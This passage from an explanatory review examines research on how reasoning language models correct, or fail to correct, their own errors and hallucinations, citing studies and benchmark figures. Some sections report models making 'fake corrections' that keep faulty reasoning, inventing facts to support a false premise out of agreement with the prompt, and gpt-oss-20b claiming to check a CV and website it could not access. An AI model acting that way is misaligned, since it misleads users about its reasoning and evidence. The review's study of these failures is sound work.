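This limits what we can conclude from their training experiment. They took chains by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times, and cut each chain at its first through sixth candidate answers to make six training sets with different amounts of reflection. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection covered only 3,405 problems, while the set with the least covered 6,754. They then trained two ordinary models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on each set.

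Models trained on the Qwen3-8B chains with the most reflection scored 4.05 points higher on average than models trained on those with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and later corrections for 0.3. With DeepSeek-R1's chains, better first answers accounted for 2.65 points and later corrections for 1.15, or about 30% of the gain.

Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Kang and colleagues compared two pairs of models before and after such training. First answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

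Kang and colleagues infer that the training makes models better at solving problems the first time but does little to help them correct mistakes. However, a model that learned to catch more of its errors before giving a first answer would also give better first answers. The trained models used about the same number of tokens to reach their first answer regardless of how much reflection their training examples contained, which leaves little room for extra checking but doesn't rule it out.

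In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of training chains that corrected a wrong answer to a right one, from none to all. This made no clear difference to the chance that a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one, which stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen. Like Kumar and colleagues' results, this suggests that imitating corrections is a poor way to learn to make them, at least when the correction comes after a complete answer.

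*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) describes a measurement that can detect earlier repairs. The researchers cut R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's chains on the 2025 AIME about every 1,000 tokens and had the model answer immediately, 100 times at each cut, using the share of right answers to measure how promising the chain was at that point. The share generally rose, with occasional drops, in chains that ended with the right answer, while it stayed low and fluctuated in unsuccessful chains.

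An error followed by a repair should appear in these curves as a drop followed by a rise, even before the chain contains a complete answer. But a rise can also mean that the model has done more of the work, so the curves can't be used to count repairs.

### Errors that lead to other errors

In *FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to trace individual errors by grouping them into trees. One language model marks the errors in a chain, and a second judges whether an earlier error led to a later one. For each error, the second model works backwards from the nearest earlier error, scoring each possible link from 1 to 5. The first earlier error to score at least 4 becomes the "parent", and an error with no parent becomes the root of a new tree.

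In the pencil problem, 3 × 12 = 38 would be a root and 38 + 5 = 43 its child. If the model then divided the 43 pencils among customers, the wrong result would be a grandchild.

They applied this to Qwen3-8B's first solution to each problem and to its later solutions in the same chain. On Math500, the first solutions averaged 3.9 trees with 5.6 errors each, or roughly 22 errors. Later solutions averaged 5.6 trees with 7.7 errors each, or about 43.

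The same model answered 95.9% of the Math500 problems correctly. If the marked errors are real, the model must have repaired, abandoned or never relied on most of them. Many may not be real errors, since a model tries out guesses as it works and a checker could easily mark a rejected guess as a mistake. Four experts agreed well with the language model about which errors led to which, but they started from errors already on the list, so their agreement doesn't show that those errors were real.

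Jiang and colleagues also corrected some errors themselves. When they fixed a later error but left its parent in place, the parent led to at least one new error soon afterwards in 84% of cases. When they corrected the root error, the finished tree had 42% as many errors as without the correction. The false count of 22 in the cipher transcript was a root error.

### Corrections that change nothing

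The researchers next inserted a statement that Qwen3-8B's reasoning contained an error, and sorted the model's responses into three kinds. In a true correction, the model finds the error and fixes it. In a refusal, it denies the error or leaves it alone. In a fake correction, it edits the text but continues with the faulty reasoning.

In a made-up example of a fake correction, the model writes "Wait, 3 × 12 is 36, not 38," and then "38 + 5 = 43". A search for admissions of error would count this as a repair, even though the model still uses 38. To tell a fake correction from an explicit recovery, we have to check which number the model uses next.

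| When the model is told of the error | True correction | Fake correction | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the first solution | 67.1% | 32.4% | 0.5% |
| During later solutions | about 5% | 64.2% | 31.1% |

The 5% is what remains after the two published figures for later solutions.

The inserted text indicated to the model that something was wrong, so these rates don't measure unprompted repair. Even with that help, about a third of the model's reactions during the first solution were fake corrections.

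The difference between the rows may be due more to distance from the error than to the solution's number. All the errors came from the first fifth of the chain, so when the model began a later solution, it had written much more text and had already reached an answer, perhaps using the error. The same problem affects Yee and colleagues' results for repeated errors.

Jiang and colleagues also measured the model's unprompted reflection. Qwen3-8B's last solution contained 62.5% fewer passages of reflection than its first, though shorter later solutions could explain part of that drop. The quality of the reflection also fell. A stronger model worked out the steps needed for a proper correction, and the share of those steps that Qwen3-8B completed was 82.1% lower in the last solution.

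### Whether continuing does harm

Jiang and colleagues argue that later solutions do more harm than good. They exclude cases where both the first solution and the later ones were right. For Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, 15.5% of the remaining cases went from right to wrong, 5.4% went from wrong to right, and 79.1% stayed wrong. The model therefore repaired 5.4 / (5.4 + 79.1), or about 6%, of its wrong first solutions. The same calculation gives 5% to 8% for all five models on this exam, and 1% to 4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

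These repair rates are close to those in Kang and colleagues' data, but the losses of correct answers differ. In their data, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 67.9% to 70.8% between the first answer and the last. Its accuracy would have fallen if it had spoiled almost three correct answers for every wrong one it repaired.

Jiang and colleagues' other results don't fit such large losses either. In their tests, Qwen3-8B's final accuracy on this exam was 61.1%. If the sorted cases describe final answers, its first solutions must have been right about 65% of the time, and discarding later solutions should have raised accuracy by about four points. Their early-stopping rule alone raised it by only 0.2 points, to 61.3%.

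The rule doesn't stop exactly at the end of the first solution, and the sorted cases may compare individual later solutions rather than final answers. The length limit could also matter, because Jiang and colleagues capped outputs at 16,000 tokens in their main tests, while Qwen3-8B averaged almost 23,000 on this exam in Kang and colleagues' stopping experiment. A model that reaches the cap while rechecking a right answer may never submit it. The evidence that models repair few wrong answers on hard problems is therefore much stronger than the evidence that continuing usually makes things worse.

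### Asking for a fuller explanation of the error

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also found that models rarely correct an answer once they have given it. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers in its later checks, and all five involved formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues sorted the steps of many chains by type and found that most reflection only checks for errors. Models much more rarely explain why something went wrong or change their approach as a result. In one example where this happened, a model was using coordinates from the code for a diagram. It found that they gave a triangle an area of 81, although the problem gave an area of 288 for just part of that triangle. It concluded that the coordinates were only for drawing, stopped relying on them, and started again.

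To test whether models could correct themselves more often, the researchers took 62 cases where DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had given a wrong first answer and failed to correct it. They cut the chain of thought after that answer and used a prompt with worked examples to ask the model to explain the error, consider what it could have done differently, and adjust its strategy. The models then corrected 43 of the 62 answers (reported as 69.3%).

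This figure is hard to interpret because of how the researchers chose the cases. A model that fails on a problem once may solve it the next time without special help. If the models normally solved each of the 62 problems half the time, they would get 31 right on a fresh attempt, on average. Chen and colleagues don't report a comparison in which the models simply tried again, so we can't tell how much the prompt helped.

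Every case also began with a wrong answer, so the models had no right answers to change to wrong ones. As in the tests that Huang and colleagues criticised, the answer key determined when the models were told to reconsider. In ordinary use, the same prompt would mostly follow right answers. The experiment shows that the models could fix many of these failures, but not that fuller reflection would raise their overall accuracy.

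### Which of their own errors models catch

Few of these results separate computational mistakes from other errors. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, gives a breakdown for five models that weren't using a thinking mode. When prompted to correct themselves, they improved 233 answers and worsened 342. Most right answers that became wrong (69.6%) did so because the model found a problem that didn't exist. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had usually repeated it (56.1%).

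| Error caught in a successful correction | Share |
|---|---|
| Formula | 28.6% |
| Calculation | 25.1% |
| Concept | 24.2% |
| Reading of the question | 15.2% |
| Extraction of the answer | 3.5% |

Among the repaired errors, formula errors were slightly more common than calculation and reading errors. We might expect the opposite if models mainly repaired errors they could check against the text, since a model often has to recall a formula from memory. But without knowing how many errors of each kind the models made, we can't say which kind they repaired most reliably. A model may also have known the right formula but picked the wrong one, and so can correct itself without learning anything new.

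### Models with hidden reasoning

The repair rates from Kang and colleagues and from Jiang and colleagues all come from open-weight models, because researchers need the full chain of thought to find a first answer that the model later changed, and developers of closed models mostly hide that text. Chen and colleagues chose open models for the same reason and left closed models such as Gemini 3 for later work.

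Yeadon and colleagues examined three leading closed models from 2026, but they read finished solutions, which may omit errors the model had already fixed in its hidden reasoning. All the cases they sorted also had right answers, so their result can't be compared with the repair rates above.

Newer models may reflect differently. Chen and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on MiniMax-M2, a more recent open model that solved 93.85% of their problems, compared with 86.63% for DeepSeek-R1. MiniMax-M2 checked for errors more often in chains that reached the right answer, which wasn't the case for the older models. This is only a correlation, and MiniMax-M2 still rarely explained what had caused an error.

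## Invented facts and reflection that reinforces them

When a model states something false about the outside world, it can often check the statement only against what it learned in training. In 2023, researchers found that chat models often defended a wrong answer with claims they could have identified as false from that knowledge alone.

### False claims in support of a wrong answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether a series of flights connected two cities, and whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The models almost always began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards.

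GPT-4 claimed that a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania and gave John P. Hale as the example. Asked in a new conversation whether Hale had studied there, GPT-4 answered that he had gone to Bowdoin. It also said 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685), but separately answered that 13 isn't a factor.

ChatGPT answered 39.87% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 16.6%. Zhang and colleagues took the false claims from the wrong explanations and asked each model about its own claims, one at a time. ChatGPT rejected 67.37% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87.03%. In the version published in 2024, LLaMA2-70B-chat rejected 94%. Zhang and colleagues call the effect snowballing, because the first error leads to others that the model wouldn't otherwise make.

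These percentages depend partly on the design of the questions. The right answer was always "yes" for the prime numbers and always "no" for the other two sets, so a slight preference for one word could greatly change a score. The follow-up questions were about false claims, so a model that tended to say "no" would seem to recognise its errors. The Bowdoin answer is better evidence that the model recognised its error, because GPT-4 supplied the correct college itself.

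Only the senator questions depend entirely on memory, and the errors on them were the easiest to fix. When the prompt included "Let's think step by step", the models got all of them right. GPT-4 had the fact about Hale but had answered before using it, as in the earlier puzzle about the price of a pen.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found a similar effect in longer answers by Qwen3 models. An unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor of 1.28 in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 2.85 in the largest (8 billion). Some of this clustering occurs because a model knows little about certain topics. In answers that contained both kinds of claim, the factors fell to 1.08 and 1.71. The factor measures how much unsupported claims cluster, not how many a model makes.

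### Reflection in chains that end wrong

*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied false knowledge in long chains of thought. The researchers wrote questions about RFCs, the documents that define internet protocols, so they could check each claim against a source.

False knowledge entered the chains in two ways. In 439 questions, the prompt was accurate but the model recalled something false. In another 484, the researchers put about three factual errors into each question, and the model gave a hallucinated answer. They compared both groups with 500 questions that the model answered correctly.

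| Average per chain | Correct answer | False recall | Errors in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| Hallucinated claims | 0.25 | 6.73 | 7.01 |
| Explicit reflections | 4.40 | 9.33 | 7.12 |
| Hedging words, such as "perhaps" | 16.9 | 37.1 | 25.7 |

Chains with false recall contained 2.12 times as many reflections as correct ones (9.33 versus 4.40), and Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection amplifies hallucinations. But the false-recall chains were also longer. Per 1,000 tokens, they had about 1.5 times as many reflections as the correct chains (6.6 versus 4.3).

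Even the smaller ratio shows only a correlation. A hard question can make a model both reconsider more and answer wrongly. The control questions seem to have been easier, since 500 of the 540 candidates passed the researchers' filter for correct answers. The researchers would have had to vary the amount of reflection on the same questions to show that reflection caused the wrong answers.

The paper's counts also complicate the conclusion. In the false-recall chains, which ended wrong, the model adopted 46% of the false claims it had recalled, corrected 42% and rejected 13%. In the correct chains, it adopted a larger share, 74%. But the false-recall chains contained about nine times as many false claims, so about three remained per chain, compared with 0.5 in the correct chains.

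The model corrected or rejected 74% of the errors in the questions. It also produced about five false claims of its own per chain and adopted more than half of them. In some chains, it recognised an error in the question, then invented facts that supported the false premise. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards agreeing with the prompt.

They report that the model resisted the errors on only 92 of 863 questions (10.66%). This probably understates how often it resists, because they kept only questions on which repeated answers agreed. A third of the 863 fell into neither the hallucinated nor the resisting group, and the model may have resisted some of the time on those.

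### How confidence can grow without evidence

Lu and colleagues propose that when a model returns to a claim, its confidence changes by

Δconf = α·f + (1 − α)·g,

where f is the support from the preceding reasoning, g is how well the claim fits the prompt, and α sets the weight of each. As a made-up example, take α = 0.5, f = −0.2 and g = 0.4. Confidence then rises by 0.1, even though the latest reasoning counted against the claim. The equation states their hypothesis, and the support for it comes mainly from their reading of individual chains.

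One of their false-recall chains develops as follows:

1. The model makes a claim, the sixth in the chain.
2. At the ninth claim, it questions itself about the sixth.
3. It answers its own question in the tenth claim, which strengthens the error.
4. A false piece of recalled knowledge then passes into the later steps.
5. The model gives a hallucinated answer.

An explicit recovery can be temporary. In another chain, reflection first leads the model to a correct claim, but the model then introduces unreasonable assumptions, each beginning with "if", recalls another supposed fact, and reasons its way to a wrong answer.

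A chain's wording sometimes shows the same growth in confidence. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) describes a question about when AAAI, a scientific society for AI, had recognised a certain person. On a low reasoning setting, gpt-oss-20b considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. On a high setting, it wrote "maybe in 2005", mentioned checking the person's CV and AAAI's online list of fellows, and later wrote "I am fairly sure it's 2005". The year was wrong. The model had no access to the CV or the website, so mentioning them added no evidence.

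### Correcting one false claim from outside

Lu and colleagues also edited hallucinated chains at one of three points and let the model continue. The model accepted 71.83% of the edits, but only 22.5% reversed the hallucinated outcome. Earlier edits had more effect than later ones.

One of the edited chains had originally gone wrong because of its third piece of knowledge. In one continuation after an edit, the model accepted the correction and dropped a later false claim, but another error remained and the answer was still wrong. In a second, the correction led the model to fix another false claim, and it reached the right answer. In a third, it rejected the edit and introduced new errors.

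An average chain contains almost seven hallucinated claims, so correcting one will often not be enough. The false mathematical facts that von Recum and colleagues inserted were easier to overcome, because the model had already solved each problem without them.

### Why a second attempt to remember may fail

If a model has no information about a fact, thinking longer can't create it. Zhao and colleagues express this as a limit on the chance of a wrong answer. Suppose that a question has m equally likely answers, and let I be the amount of information about the right one that the trained model contains. However long the model thinks,

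P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m.

If the model knows nothing about a person's birthday, then I = 0 and m = 365, so it must be wrong at least 88% of the time. This limit is loose, since a blind guess is wrong 99.7% of the time, but it holds however many times the model reconsiders, because each new attempt draws on the same trained model.

Asking a model the same question several times can still reveal a guess if the answers differ, as DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday did. This helps less when the model repeats the same falsehood. The most accurate of the seven detection methods Lu and colleagues tested compares the meanings of many sampled answers. It was right 79% of the time but could take two hours to check a text of about 1,000 tokens.

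Zhao and colleagues also tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to outside sources, and told most of the models to answer only when sure. For most models, longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy, and several gave more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5 when their reasoning became more than eight times as long.

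These increases came mostly from models attempting more questions. Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers on SimpleQA, 95.0% were to questions it had declined when it thought less. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers with more thinking, but in 93.1% of the cases where it avoided an earlier error, it declined to answer.

Zhao and colleagues see confirmation bias in gpt-oss-20b's chains. Their better evidence is that at high effort the model repeated its wrong answer more often after first reaching it, with invented supporting details. They also cite how early the wrong answer first appeared, which was 17.2% of the way through the chain at high effort and 45.7% at low effort. But the high-effort chains were eight times as long, so the model probably took longer to reach the wrong answer, using about three times as many tokens.

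### Recalling related facts

More thinking can help when a model has learned a fact but can't retrieve it immediately. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning helped all three answer factual questions, most of which needed no logical steps.

Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and put the recalled facts in the prompt, leaving out the statement that gave the answer, and the model again answered correctly. When they replaced those facts with meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king.

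However, part of the benefit of reasoning doesn't depend on what the model writes. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% when its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model seems to use the extra tokens for calculation that the text doesn't show.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes how a model can infer a fact it hasn't stored. For example, a model may know that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk, a well-known club there in the 1990s, put on early gigs by new bands. It can then infer that Oasis played at the Boardwalk. Zhao and colleagues' limit still applies, but related facts raise I above zero here, whereas a birthday has no such connections to other facts.

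The recalled facts can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's chains with a search-enabled model.

| Questions | Right answers, all recalled facts correct | Right answers, at least one false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions (facts about people, places and other entities) | 71.1% | 32.2% |

About a quarter to a third of the chains with a false fact still ended in the right answer, though some of these may not be recoveries.

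Most of the gap between the columns may come from differences in the questions, since models are more likely both to invent facts and to answer wrongly on obscure topics. Gekhman and colleagues also simulated choosing among several chains for the same question. On SimpleQA-Verified, choosing only chains that stated facts gave 30.2% accuracy, and also requiring those facts to be correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the same requirement raised accuracy from 58.4% to 59.8%. False facts seem to lower accuracy somewhat on a given question, but much less than the table suggests.

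### Declining to answer

When a model can't recall or infer a fact, it can still avoid a false answer by responding "I don't know." Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test updated in October 2026, measures how well models do this. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

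Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54) and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%) and a net score of 46. The other figures below follow from these definitions and are approximate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

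Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 4%. But a model can have a low rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score 0%. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model without reasoning.

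By the formula of Kalai and colleagues, with the net score's one-point penalty for a wrong answer, a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, which is too low a threshold for a medical dose.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, also allowed it to express uncertainty. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report, the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly without search and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong.

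### Looking the fact up

Search gives a model information it hasn't memorized. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini questions about hard-to-find facts, with and without a search tool. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

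OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 show a similar benefit from search in ordinary use. Up to 10.9% of responses contained incorrect information with browsing off and 5.8% with it on, according to the press article *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). Search roughly halved the rate but left a substantial number of errors. A model can misread a page, rely on a bad one, or not search for a claim when its confidence is already high.

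A false claim also becomes harder to catch as later steps build on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* tested this by inserting 346 false facts into a financial analysis that passed through four AI agents, which turned raw figures into calculations, then prose, then approved conclusions. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the last. The test used several agents rather than one model's chain of thought, but it suggests that a model should look up a fact when it first states it, while there is still a single figure or name to search for.
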